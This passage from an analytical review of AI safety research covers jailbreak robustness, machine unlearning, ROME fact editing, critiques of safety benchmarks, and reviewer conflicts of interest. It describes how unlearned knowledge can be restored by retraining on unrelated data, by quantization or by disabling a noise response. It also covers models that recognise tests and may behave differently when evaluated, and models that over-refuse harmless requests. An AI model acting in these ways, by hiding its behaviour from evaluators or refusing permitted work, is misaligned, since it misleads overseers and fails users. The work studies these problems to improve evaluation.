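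Another objection is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks, since a model should never give out certain information in any context. Rando and colleagues answer that the same information can take so many forms that such a rule is hard to define or check. Their answer is convincing for broad subjects, but less so for a narrow category of information that experts can describe precisely.

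Some researchers think several imperfect safeguards together may be enough. Rando and colleagues accept that such systems have protected users but worry that complicated, secret defences prevent outsiders from testing them properly. Others point out that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this may generally be true but attribute it mostly to better average performance, and say determined attackers can still get harmful output from most models.

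These concessions make the title an exaggeration. If a successful attack once took a few minutes and now takes an expert several days, the worst case hasn't changed, but far fewer people can carry out the attack. A success rate doesn't show this improvement unless it's reported with a limit on the attacker's effort. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues recommended that, for attackers with no limit on how much they can change an image, researchers report the size of the change needed instead of the success rate. The equivalent for jailbreaks would be the number of queries or hours of work needed to succeed. Hours would vary with the attacker's skill, but even a rough figure would measure progress better than another success rate near 100%.

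### Repeating authors' own figures

Rando and colleagues point out that the original evaluations of some defences overestimated their robustness, and Wang and colleagues found in 2025 that most of the guardrails they tested gave little protection against an adaptive attack. A developer's own figure for a defence covers only the attacks that developer tried, so it probably understates the danger. Figures from papers that introduce attacks often overstate it, because a lenient judge makes a new attack look stronger. A survey that repeats both kinds of figure combines opposite biases, which may not cancel out.

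Without running experiments, survey authors can make reported figures much easier to interpret by giving the threat model and judge beside each one and saying whether anyone other than the developers has tried to break the defence. If nobody has, they should present the figure as the developers' claim.

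## Reviews of machine unlearning and model editing

Rando and colleagues noticed that machine unlearning is difficult for many of the same reasons as defending against jailbreaks. A developer who says a model has forgotten something is claiming that no prompt will recover it, and often that further training won't either. Reviewers of unlearning also disagree about what it is for, which makes it hard for them to agree on whether it works.

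Machine unlearning was first developed for legal reasons. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have companies delete their personal data, and machine learning researchers often assume that this right extends to models trained on the data. Destroying a model because one person objects would be extreme, so they looked for ways to remove only that person's data from it. Safety researchers later took up the idea as a way to remove models' ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks.

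### The unlearning objective

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, describe a common formulation, in which developers make this total as small as possible:

average loss on the forget set + λ × average loss on the retain set

The forget set contains prompts about the unwanted material, each paired with the reply developers want instead, such as "I don't know". The retain set contains ordinary prompts with their usual replies. The loss is again a negative log probability, this time of the desired reply, and λ sets the weight given to preserving everything else.

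Suppose one version of a model gives the desired reply with probability 0.9 on the forget set but only 0.5 on the retain set, while a gentler version has probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9. If λ is 1, the total losses are 0.80 and 0.62, so the gentler version scores better. If λ is 0.1, they are 0.17 and 0.52, so the first version scores better even though it damages ordinary answers.

The reply a model learns to give in place of the unlearned content also matters. One team made a model forget the Harry Potter books by training it on text with substitute words, such as "Skyball" for "Quidditch". Liu and colleagues point out that this makes unlearning hard to distinguish from hallucination. Training the model to refuse avoids the problem, but it can then refuse harmless questions too.

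Another method, gradient ascent, uses no replacement reply and instead increases the loss on the original text. Cutting the text's probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the loss from 4.6 to 9.2, and because the loss has no upper limit, training can keep raising it while the model's other abilities collapse. Negative preference optimization reduces this risk by adapting DPO. It treats the text to be forgotten as the rejected reply and uses no preferred reply.

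### Retraining without the data

The usual standard for unlearning is a model retrained from scratch without the unwanted data, since data can't have influenced a model that wasn't trained on it. Few developers can afford to retrain an LLM this way. Each deletion request could require another training run, and the developer would first have to find every copy of the data.

Some methods reduce the amount of retraining by dividing the training data among separately trained parts of a model, so that a deletion requires retraining only one part. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) accepts that methods like this can give the same guarantee as full retraining. But developers have to plan for them before training, so they can't apply them to existing models such as Llama 3.

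The TOFU benchmark tests unlearning on invented authors. Researchers briefly train a model on the authors' biographies, then try to make it forget some of them. They compare the result with another copy trained only on the authors it should remember, which takes little compute because the authors are invented. Facts from one short training run may be easier to remove than facts that appear thousands of times in a model's training data, so success on TOFU is weak evidence that a method could remove a famous novel.

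*Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (Thaker et al., 2024) argues that many benchmarks share properties that can exaggerate progress. Thaker and colleagues demonstrate this by attacking particular algorithms, though they say their target is the benchmarks' general design. For instance, a test with separate questions about forgotten and remembered authors can't show what happens when one question mentions both.

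Even perfect retraining may not stop a model from producing unwanted outputs. The image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its developers used no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but the model can still draw something very like him because people had shared their own photographs from places such as Disney World. Bogen and colleagues use this example to distinguish between two goals, removing data's influence from a model and suppressing certain outputs, either of which a developer can achieve without the other.

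### How the purpose changes the test

| Purpose | What counts as success | Is retraining without the known data enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Honouring a deletion request | The person's records no longer influence the model | Often, if the complaint is about lack of consent |
| Keeping private facts from users | The model doesn't reveal or infer them | No, since it may infer them from data about similar people |
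| Copyright | Outputs don't infringe, but lawful uses remain possible | No, since similar material may remain in the data |
| Dangerous knowledge | The model gives no meaningful help, even under attack | No, since it may rebuild the knowledge from harmless facts |

Deciding what to delete is often the hard part of unlearning for privacy. If a woman asks a company to remove her pictures, it has to decide whether to include family photographs, or a stranger's picture with her in the background. Deleting them all may still not protect her, because a user could give the model her age and address, and it could infer her health from what it learned about similar people.

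For copyright, American courts ask whether a work's expression is "substantially similar" to the original's, and no formula settles that. A parody of Spider-Man may be lawful, so unlearning that leaves a model unable to produce anything like him removes too much. A filter that blocks infringing images has to recognize Spider-Man, so the system as a whole still contains information about him even if the model no longer does.

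Dangerous knowledge is even harder to remove, because it may not come from any particular document. A model can work out formulas for toxic molecules from a school chemistry course, and removing all school chemistry would ruin the model for legitimate users. A user can also paste a recipe into the prompt and ask for help with a difficult step. Bogen and colleagues note that WMDP, a popular multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, doesn't account for this kind of help.

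### Three reviews of unlearning

Liu and colleagues, a different team from the one that surveyed DPO, are the most optimistic of the three groups. The 14 of them came from universities, IBM and ByteDance. They believe unlearning could become an essential part of managing LLMs. They also suggest it as a cheaper alternative to RLHF, because unlearning uses examples of bad replies, which users can report, while RLHF needs good ones, which companies often have to pay people for. They want evaluators to attack unlearned models, for example by translating questions the models should no longer answer into another language.

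"Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models" argues that researchers underestimate influence functions, which estimate how removing training data would change a model. Its main example is a method that two of its co-authors, Jinghan Jia and Sijia Liu, helped develop. The review is more sceptical of methods that only change the prompt, although two other co-authors, Chris Yuhao Liu and Yang Liu, had worked on one.

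Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, think unlearning is promising for removing specific data but has fundamental limits as a way to control what a model can do. They argue that facts can be fairly local, while an ability comes from combining many pieces of knowledge. Unlearning can also make a model less safe. For example, a model that has unlearned a kind of security flaw may write code that contains it.

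Successive deletion requests create another problem, because fulfilling each one can slightly damage the model. If each deletion reduced the model's remaining performance by 1%, 50 deletions would reduce its original performance by about 39%.

Barez and colleagues sometimes present possibilities as if they were findings. They write that a model made to forget weapons knowledge "may develop new synthesis pathways that are harder to detect", cite no experiment that shows this, and then draw conclusions from "this observation". Their case for caution is strongest where they cite tests in which knowledge returned after further training.

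The review's 19 names also overstate how many people wrote it. According to its contribution statement, Barez wrote most of the text and two others made substantial contributions. Nine more gave feedback or helped with editing, and the statement doesn't mention the other seven. The statement is more informative than the notice on the mechanistic interpretability review, which didn't identify who held which view.

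Bogen and colleagues had the widest range of expertise. They included lawyers and policy researchers as well as computer scientists, many of them at Google or Microsoft. Some had developed unlearning methods. Nicolas Papernot and Christopher Choquette-Choo, for example, had co-written an influential 2021 paper on reducing the computation needed for retraining. The group deliberately left detailed comparisons of methods to other surveys and examined what a given method could achieve under a particular law.

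Their distinction between removal and suppression is the most useful idea in the three reviews, because developers can use it to decide what kind of evidence to collect. They are also right that unlearning can't control how people use a model's outputs, but this is less informative, since no change to a model can do that. They conclude that courts and regulators should expect reasonable efforts from companies rather than perfect results.

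The three reviews share some authors. Stephen Casper, who led the critical review of RLHF, co-wrote Liu's and Barez's reviews, and Sanmi Koyejo co-wrote Liu's and Bogen's. The reviews' agreement that current methods are easy to attack is therefore slightly weaker evidence than agreement among three separate teams would be.

### Whether forgotten knowledge returns

Further training often restores what a model seemed to have forgotten. Barez and colleagues cite six papers as evidence that a few examples can be enough. In some studies, the new training data were harmless and unrelated to the forgotten subject.

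Recovery after retraining on unrelated data is stronger evidence that knowledge survived unlearning. If a model answers virology questions after researchers retrain it on virology, the new data may have taught it the answers. Unrelated text can't teach virology, so if the model recovers the answers after training on that instead, much of the knowledge must have survived. Liu and colleagues cite a similar case in which a model reproduced copyrighted text again after researchers merely stored its weights at lower precision.

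Many methods seem to hide knowledge without removing it. In representation misdirection, developers train the model so that a dangerous topic produces activations that resemble random noise. Barez and colleagues cite an analysis that attributed much of the effect to noise the model adds when it detects the topic. Someone who can switch off that reaction may find the knowledge intact.

A fair test would compare the unlearned model with one that never saw the data. Both can learn the material from new examples, so the test should measure whether the unlearned model learns it faster. Another test is to retrain the unlearned model on some of the forgotten facts and then ask it about others that can't be guessed from them. If it can now answer those too, unlearning hadn't removed them.

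Several teams have trained models to resist this kind of recovery. In January 2025, Barez and colleagues judged that these methods greatly reduced efficiency, stability or performance on harmless tasks. That October, *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* still described the field as in its early stages, with fundamental problems in defining and evaluating unlearning. In an extended version of work they had presented at a 2025 conference, Bogen and colleagues thought the methods were unlikely to improve significantly soon.

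On this evidence, a developer releasing a model's weights in 2026 could not safely rely on unlearning alone to keep dangerous knowledge from a determined user. The risk is smaller for a company that keeps the weights private and doesn't let customers train the model, though jailbreaks can still recover unlearned material.

### How ROME changes a fact

Model editing is meant to replace a model's answer with a specific new one, whereas developers who use unlearning may not care what the model says instead of the forgotten answer. The best-known editing method is rank-one model editing (ROME), from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022).

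"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT", which introduced ROME, first looked for where a model stores facts. It used causal tracing, a form of activation patching in which the corrupted prompt has a scrambled subject. The results pointed to the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name.

They then treated a weight matrix, W, in one of these layers as a memory that turns keys into values. The key, k, is the pattern of activations that represents a subject such as the Space Needle, the observation tower in Seattle. The value is what the matrix produces from it. To move the tower to London, ROME searches for a new value, v, that makes the model answer "London". It then adds a matrix, Δ, chosen so that

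(W + Δ)k = v

A matrix of this form will do it:

Δ = (v − Wk)uᵀ / (uᵀk)

Here u can be any vector for which uᵀk isn't zero. Δ has rank one because it is a column multiplied by a row. For another subject with key q, the edit changes the output by (v − Wk) multiplied by uᵀq/uᵀk. If that ratio is 0.1 for the Eiffel Tower, the edit changes the Eiffel Tower's value a tenth as much as the Space Needle's. ROME uses statistics about many subjects to choose a u that keeps such side effects small. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies the same update to Mamba, a type of network other than a transformer.

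Researchers usually check three things after an edit: whether the model gives the new answer, whether it still does when the question is rephrased, and whether its answers about other subjects stay the same. Passing the first check means little if the model fails the third. When ROME's developers used ordinary fine-tuning to edit GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, every edit worked, but the model got nearly 90% of prompts about neighbouring subjects wrong. They reported that ROME was the only method they tested that both generalized and left other facts alone. The comparison covered 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL and 2,000 to GPT-J, but the developers ran it themselves.

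### One edit and its consequences

The Space Needle edit should change many answers besides the one that the developer asked for.

| Question | Before | After | Standard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the Space Needle? | Seattle | London | The edit works |
| Which city should I visit to see the Space Needle? | Seattle | London | Rephrasing |
| Where is Pike Place Market? | Seattle | Seattle | Other facts |
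| Which country is the Space Needle in? | United States | United Kingdom | None |
| Is the Space Needle in the same city as Big Ben? | No | Yes | None |
| Why did people build the Space Needle? | For Seattle's 1962 world's fair | Unclear | None |

Researchers have since built benchmarks for such consequences, including multi-step questions. The last row is harder to test because nobody knows the right answer. If someone moved the tower to London last year, its original purpose hasn't changed, but if it was always there, the model's history of the tower, and perhaps of the fair, has to change too.

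*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) uses the same edit to show that editing methods often lack context. A person who heard the claim would consider who made it and what they meant, but an editing method usually receives only a prompt and a new answer.

### Whether locating a fact helps to edit it

ROME's inventors found that edits worked best in the places causal tracing had identified, and took this as evidence that tracing showed where the model stored facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Peter Hase and colleagues, 2023) tested this connection and found that the layer where tracing located a fact was a poor guide to which layer to edit.

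The two findings are compatible. ROME edits the same layer for every fact (layer 6 in GPT-J), chosen from tracing results averaged over many facts. That average can identify a layer that usually works even if tracing a particular fact doesn't help choose a better layer for it. A successful edit also doesn't prove that the model stored the fact in that layer, because the edit could change the output even if the fact were stored elsewhere.

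In practice, people often skip causal tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of whether editing can change a model's moral judgements, used ROME with a software library's default layer and did no tracing.

This matters for unlearning because Liu and colleagues recommend locating the relevant part of a model, for example by causal tracing, and changing only that part. Hase also co-wrote their review, but its discussion of localization doesn't mention his contrary result. Changing fewer weights may still take less compute and do less damage, but a developer should test that instead of inferring it from a trace.

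### Surveys by editing researchers and their critics

In *Editing Large Language Models* (2023), Yao, Wang and colleagues surveyed model editing methods and tested the leading ones themselves. Most of them were at Zhejiang University, where the group also develops EasyEdit, the library used in *CounterMoral*. They describe the goal of editing as changing a model's behaviour in one domain without harming it elsewhere, and wanted to help readers choose a method for a particular task.

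Many of the same people wrote *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024). They compare an LLM to a knowledge base, which should hold a lot of information and allow precise corrections. They also say they are introducing the concept of knowledge editing for LLMs, which is odd because they had surveyed the subject the year before and other researchers had been publishing editing methods since at least 2021.

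A shared library makes experiments easier to compare, but a mistake in it can affect many of them. *CounterMoral* left out a method called MEND because it performed unexpectedly badly, which the paper attributed to a probable error in the editing library it used. The team didn't confirm the error, but a less careful team might have reported the poor scores as a weakness of MEND.

Hase and colleagues question whether an LLM is like a knowledge base. They list 12 open problems: five about defining the task, three about building benchmarks, and four about whether LLMs have editable beliefs. A model may express different beliefs depending on whose voice the prompt suggests, which would make it unclear whose belief an edit should change.

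"Fundamental Problems With Model Editing" treats editing as a form of belief revision, which philosophers have studied for decades without agreeing on a complete theory. Suppose a developer edits a model to believe that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both be Canadian, or both come from somewhere else, and the edit doesn't determine which the model should believe. Larger changes are even harder to judge. A model edited to believe that the moon is made of cheese would also need a new explanation of the samples the Apollo astronauts brought back.

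Hase and colleagues propose a Bayesian standard, under which new information should change the probabilities of related claims by the right amount. Suppose 5% of the people in some data are lawyers, but 60% of those who attended law school are. If an edit adds the fact that Ana attended law school to a model with no other information about her, the probability the model assigns to her being a lawyer should rise from 5% to 60%. A test that only checks whether the model outputs the new fact would not detect a failure to make this change.

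To apply the standard, they trained a language model from scratch on sentences generated from facts in Wikidata, an open database. They also fitted a Bayesian model to the same data so they could compare its exact probabilities with the language model's after each edit. Edits generalized poorly to related facts, and the language model's probabilities consistently differed from the Bayesian model's.

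This is a much clearer test than asking people to guess what should follow from a fictional fact. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that it is also artificial, because a commercial LLM learns from text that nobody could summarize in an exact Bayesian model. Some uses don't require such a demanding standard. Passing the three usual tests may be enough for a company that wants a chatbot to name its new chief executive, but if the company wants the model to reason about the appointment, the related beliefs need to change as well.

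Some editing researchers have reached similar conclusions. *Stable Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2024) criticizes earlier methods for assuming that a model stores each fact in one place and in isolation. It instead trains the model on varied descriptions of the new fact and on related information, and reports better results than other editing methods, including on questions that take several steps. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) cites several papers on the harms of editing, including one that reports "gradual and catastrophic forgetting" after many edits. Repeated editing can therefore cause the same kind of cumulative damage as repeated unlearning, even when each edit passes its own tests.

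## Reviews of safety benchmarks and evaluations

An edited or unlearned model can pass its tests without having changed in the way its developers wanted. Some reviewers study such tests by collecting benchmarks, which are sets of test items with a rule for scoring the answers, and checking whether the scores support the claims people base on them.

### A refusal test that a useless model passes

Suppose a benchmark scores a model by how many of 100 harmful requests it refuses. A model that refuses everything, including requests for recipes, scores 100% but is useless. A model that answers ordinary questions and refuses 92 of the harmful requests ranks below it, with a score of 92%.

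A benchmark's construct validity depends on what its makers claim it measures. The score here is an accurate count of refusals of these requests, but it is poor evidence of whether a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, because the top-scoring model never had to distinguish them.

The usual fix for a benchmark that rewards refusal is to add a second test of harmless requests that sound harmful, such as how to kill a Python process, and count refusals as errors. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that models with better scores on refusal tended to have worse scores on over-refusal, a trade-off that developers hide if they report only one of the two.

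Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found the same weakness in a published benchmark. (They are a different team from the one that tested guardrails.) R-Judge asks a model to read records of what AI agents did and label each one safe or unsafe. Its headline score, F1, combines precision, the share of "unsafe" labels that are right, with recall, the share of unsafe records that the model catches. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1:

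F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.690

Five of the 21 real models scored lower than they would have by always giving the same answer, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent. On balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on safe and on unsafe records, a constant answer scores 0.5, no better than guessing.

### How 445 benchmark papers support their claims

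Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, looked for such problems across LLM benchmarks in general. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. GPT-4o mini narrowed these to 522, and human reviewers to 445.

Twenty-nine experts then answered a fixed set of questions about each paper, covering the phenomenon the benchmark is meant to measure, the task, the metric and the claims. For GSM8K, the maths test in Li's study of training losses, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is solving school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer matches exactly.

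| What the paper did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined the phenomenon | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with similar ones | 35.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Bean and colleagues judged 47.8% of the definitions contested, so only about 41% of the papers gave a definition that most researchers would accept. "Harmlessness" is one of the contested terms.

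A benchmark's size matters when ranking models. If one model passes 80% of 200 items and another passes 83%, each score has a standard error of almost three percentage points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Most papers had only one main reviewer. Bean and colleagues collected two reviews for a random 46 papers, and the average agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, equivalent to agreeing about 76% of the time on a yes-or-no question. The table is therefore good evidence that few papers use statistical tests, but only weak evidence about differences of a few points.

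Only 8.1% of the papers concerned alignment, and the search missed benchmarks that companies released without peer review. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. It found that 81% test only for known, predefined risks and 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass rates. Only 36 grade how severe a harm is. On the rest, a model that insults a user can score the same as one that helps a user build a weapon.

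Yu and colleagues suggest adjusting for how often people make each kind of request:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of self-harm requests, which made up 0.05% of a sample of real conversations, so the estimate is about one unsafe reply in 90,000 queries. Two of the four estimates in the table don't follow from the formula. The table lists 1.15% for violence and 0.12% for sexual content, but the inputs produce 0.15% and 0.90%, which makes sexual content the higher of the two. It still makes sense to adjust for how common each type of request is, provided the arithmetic is correct.

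### SafetyPrompts

In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 open datasets for testing or improving the safety of LLMs. They put a list of 44 datasets on a website, advertised it on Twitter and Reddit, and received suggestions for 51 more. They found another 49 by following the references in these datasets' papers. They chose this method over keyword search, which returned thousands of results and still missed relevant work, such as bias tests whose papers never mention "safety". Two authors checked every candidate against written rules, and the team published its reasons for each exclusion.

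They call the result a systematic review, and its rules for inclusion are explicit, as that term requires. But nobody could repeat the search, because it depended on who happened to see a post. They admit that they probably missed some datasets.

Of the 144 datasets, 53 cover safety broadly, 33 cover social bias and 23 cover values. Another 25 each cover one narrow subject, such as sycophancy. The review excludes tests of images, audio and code. The largest gap it reveals is in languages other than English, since 113 datasets are only in English. Few datasets record how people really talk to chatbots, and about half consist of prompts written by hand, mostly by researchers. Jailbreak tests are growing in number, but they represent skilled attackers much better than vulnerable users who mean no harm.

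Röttger and colleagues also examined 29 model releases that were prominent in July 2024. Sixteen reported some numerical safety results, and 11 of those used private data. Eight releases used TruthfulQA, the most popular open dataset, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

SafetyPrompts, a review of open datasets for language model safety by Paul Röttger and three colleagues, does not rate the datasets, on the grounds that a dataset's usefulness depends on its purpose. Ratings would also have required Röttger to judge his own work, since he had helped create XSTest, a test of needless refusals. Eleven of the datasets had an author at Bocconi University, where three of the four reviewers worked.

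### Measuring whether a safety score tracks capability

TruthfulQA is a popular safety benchmark, but its scores closely follow models' general ability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) named their paper, *Safetywashing*, after the practice of presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. They call it a meta-analysis, but they compared scores for one set of models instead of pooling estimates from earlier studies.

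They began with 26 chat models and 12 capability tests and put the scores in a table, B, with a row for each model and a column for each test. They rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A standard technique, principal component analysis, then found the set of weights, PC₁, that spreads the models out most. The score for model i is the weighted sum of its results:

capabilities scoreᵢ = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

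This single number captured about 71% of the variation among the chat models. The next step compares it with a safety benchmark:

capabilities correlation = corr(capabilities score, safety score)

Ren and colleagues used Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings. For n models without ties it equals

1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, Σd² is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, or 80%.

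Higher safety scores always indicate safer results, so a positive correlation means that more capable models look safer. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 40% as low.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral judgements | 82.2% |
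| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives chat replies that a judge prefers | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists them | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the benchmarks examined had high correlations. The threshold is imprecise, since with 26 models, a measured correlation of 40% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0 to 70%.

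### What a high correlation shows

The capabilities of these models predict most of their ranking on ETHICS, so the benchmark adds little information about which model is better. A company that advertises a higher score may only have trained a larger model.

A rank correlation doesn't show that a property is unimportant, or that the best model has enough of it. Five models that give dangerous medical advice in 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of cases rank the same as five that do so a hundred times less often, so the rank correlation is identical for both groups.

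The negative correlations show that the direction of a benchmark's correlation with capability matters as well as its strength. Capability predicts WMDP scores even better than ETHICS scores, but more capable models score higher on ETHICS and lower on WMDP. Ren and colleagues consider WMDP safe from safetywashing, and they are right, because a developer can't raise that score by making a model more capable. Desai and colleagues, who wanted to know whether benchmarks measure different things, ignored the sign of a correlation when deciding which concept a benchmark fits.

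If a benchmark captures a safety property well and its scores correlate strongly with general capabilities, Ren and colleagues expect more capable models to improve on it anyway, so they suggest that researchers may do more good working on other problems. In a forum post about the paper, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, they wrote that such issues "will shrink in importance as capabilities inevitably improve". This advice is reasonable if the trend continues and the improvement comes before serious harm does, but the correlation doesn't establish either condition.

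Their own work on calibration suggests changing the measure before abandoning the property. The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, and lower is better. For right-or-wrong answers it splits into two parts:

Brier score = average of (accuracy − confidence)² + average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

The Brier score, where lower is better, can rank a more accurate model above a better calibrated one. A model that is always 80% confident and right 90% of the time scores 0.01 for calibration error plus 0.09 for the variance in whether it is right, a total of 0.10. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its total is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure based on calibration error alone had a correlation of 20.1%.

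### Replies and later checks

Readers of the forum post objected that newer models are usually more capable and have had more safety training, so a correlation may reflect the history of AI development rather than anything about the benchmark. They also objected that someone could lower a correlation by choosing models with extra safety training. An author agreed that the correlations aren't causal and depend on the choice of models, but defended them as a practical starting point and suggested comparing models built with similar techniques.

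Another reader pointed out that correlation doesn't measure the size of the gains. If every model scores between 50% and 51%, nobody can advertise the difference, even if capability predicts the scores well. The author largely accepted this. The author also concedes in a footnote to the post that correlations change, and that TruthfulQA's was lower among weaker models.

Desai and colleagues partly confirm the original finding. In their data, benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with other tests of the same concept. For example, BBQ, a bias test, includes questions such as who is strong, given only that Maria and John often go to the gym. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that picks John may be prejudiced or may just reason badly. BBQ's accuracy scores correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning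 tests than with scores on other bias tests.

They also found that benchmarks with the same scoring format tended to rank models alike, and that format predicted similar rankings better than the concept being measured did. This may explain part of the pattern that Ren and colleagues found, since their version of TruthfulQA was multiple-choice, like many capability tests, and their jailbreak tests were not. It can't explain the MT-Bench result, since an LLM judges written replies in that benchmark.

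Wang and colleagues show that testing too few models can mislead and that the choice of metric matters. With seven models, they found an apparent trade-off between recognizing harmless records on R-Judge and avoiding harmful tasks on another benchmark, AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. On the same R-Judge answers, balanced accuracy had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with only 0.16 for accuracy on harmless records alone.

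### What counting can and can't settle

Taxonomy surveys rarely explain how papers were found or report how many have a given fault. Bean et al., Röttger et al. and Yu et al. each report counts from a defined collection. Bean's and Röttger's teams also describe their searches and used more than one reader for at least part of the work. Such counts are easier to challenge than a remark that evaluation is often poor, because a critic can recount the papers or dispute a category.

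The counts describe what benchmark makers reported, but a paper can include a clear definition and error bars and still measure the wrong thing. Combining the benchmarks' results into one estimate wouldn't fix this. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), which follows a medical standard for reporting systematic reviews, gives no pooled estimate because the studies it covers differ too much in their threat models and judges.

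A buyer cannot use any of these reviews to determine which model is safe. Of the 18 models Wang and colleagues compared, Llama 3.1 8B had the best score on AgentHarm and the worst on R-Judge's harmless records. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so a model that tries and fails can look as safe as one that refuses. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of 40 benchmarks, also reports that different benchmarks produce contradictory rankings.

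Published papers also reveal little about how people use benchmarks. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) reports interviews with five developers of safety benchmarks, who described a gap between how they intended their tests to be used and the tests' practical value for deployed systems. They had trouble getting raters to agree and didn't know how to make results hold outside the test. Five people can't represent the field, but a count of papers would have missed these problems.

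### Models that recognize a test

Even a well-designed benchmark can mislead if a model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently, a problem researchers call evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may behave well because someone is testing it, or badly because it detects a simulation in which its actions have no consequences.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activations of all six models studied. At the best layer, a probe would rank a random test prompt above a random ordinary one more than 70% of the time, where chance is 50%. This doesn't show that the models use the information. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), based on 37 open models, finds that detecting a test and changing behaviour because of it can diverge substantially.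 Signs that a model has detected a test are therefore a reason to investigate its safety score, but not enough to discard it.

Evaluation awareness also makes the correlations between safety scores and capability harder to interpret. It seems to increase with model size, so larger models may look safer partly because they are better at spotting tests. A researcher who followed the advice to leave highly correlated problems to scaling could neglect a problem that scaling had only hidden. Reviewers could record whether a benchmark's makers checked for evaluation awareness, but the results would be hard to compare because developers currently report it with different metrics.

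## Whether method developers or outsiders write better reviews

Röttger and colleagues did not rate the safety datasets they collected. If they had, three of the four authors would have been grading a test they had helped create. Many reviewers in alignment are in a similar position, because in a small field the people who know a method best are often its developers.

### The positions an author can hold

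Method developers have a stake in a review, while outsiders may want different things from it. A user applies the methods to a practical problem and mainly wants to know which one works. A researcher in an adjacent area studies the same problem with other tools and may gain if the reviewed methods look weak. A critic has no method at stake, but one known for breaking other people's defences has a reputation to keep up.

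In *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences*, Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster (2013) consider someone who published a new method six months ago less neutral than someone who has often used several of the rival methods as a statistical consultant.

Whoever commissions a review can also influence it by choosing the question or the authors. Schmidt Sciences is the only known commissioner in the cases discussed so far. Uttley and Montgomery (2017), in *The influence of the team in conducting a systematic review*, list sponsorship and researchers' allegiances among the main sources of bias. They add that people who question a review rarely look at who was on the team.

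One person can hold several of these positions. Stephen Casper led the RLHF review and co-wrote the mechanistic interpretability review, two reviews of unlearning, and the 2022 interpretability survey, which cited his own method for finding attacks. Eric Michaud co-wrote the RLHF and mechanistic interpretability reviews. Mor Geva and Stella Biderman co-wrote the mechanistic interpretability review and the 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues. Asking how an author is connected to each method therefore makes more sense than dividing the field into developers and outsiders.

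### The argument for developers

Developers know about failures that nobody published. Boulesteix and her co-authors imagine ten teams with the same promising idea, which doesn't work. Eight teams get disappointing results and publish nothing. The ninth gets a false positive and the tenth adjusts the method until it looks good, and both publish. An outsider who reads everything in print will find two successes, while a member of one of the other eight teams knows of at least one failure. But developers may not report their own failures, for obvious reasons. An outsider can also ask the eight teams what happened.

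Developers also know how to make a method work, including details that never reach a paper. SimPO's poor result in Li's study shows why this matters, since the study used settings far from those SimPO's inventors recommend. However, this knowledge distorts a comparison if the authors have it for only one of the methods. A method that works only when its inventors run it is of limited use to anyone else, and reviewers should say so.

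The last advantage is that employees of AI companies can study models and records of human feedback that other people never see. This access matters more for new experiments than for reviews, which mostly summarize published work. Readers also can't check a judgement that rests on private evidence.

### The argument for outsiders

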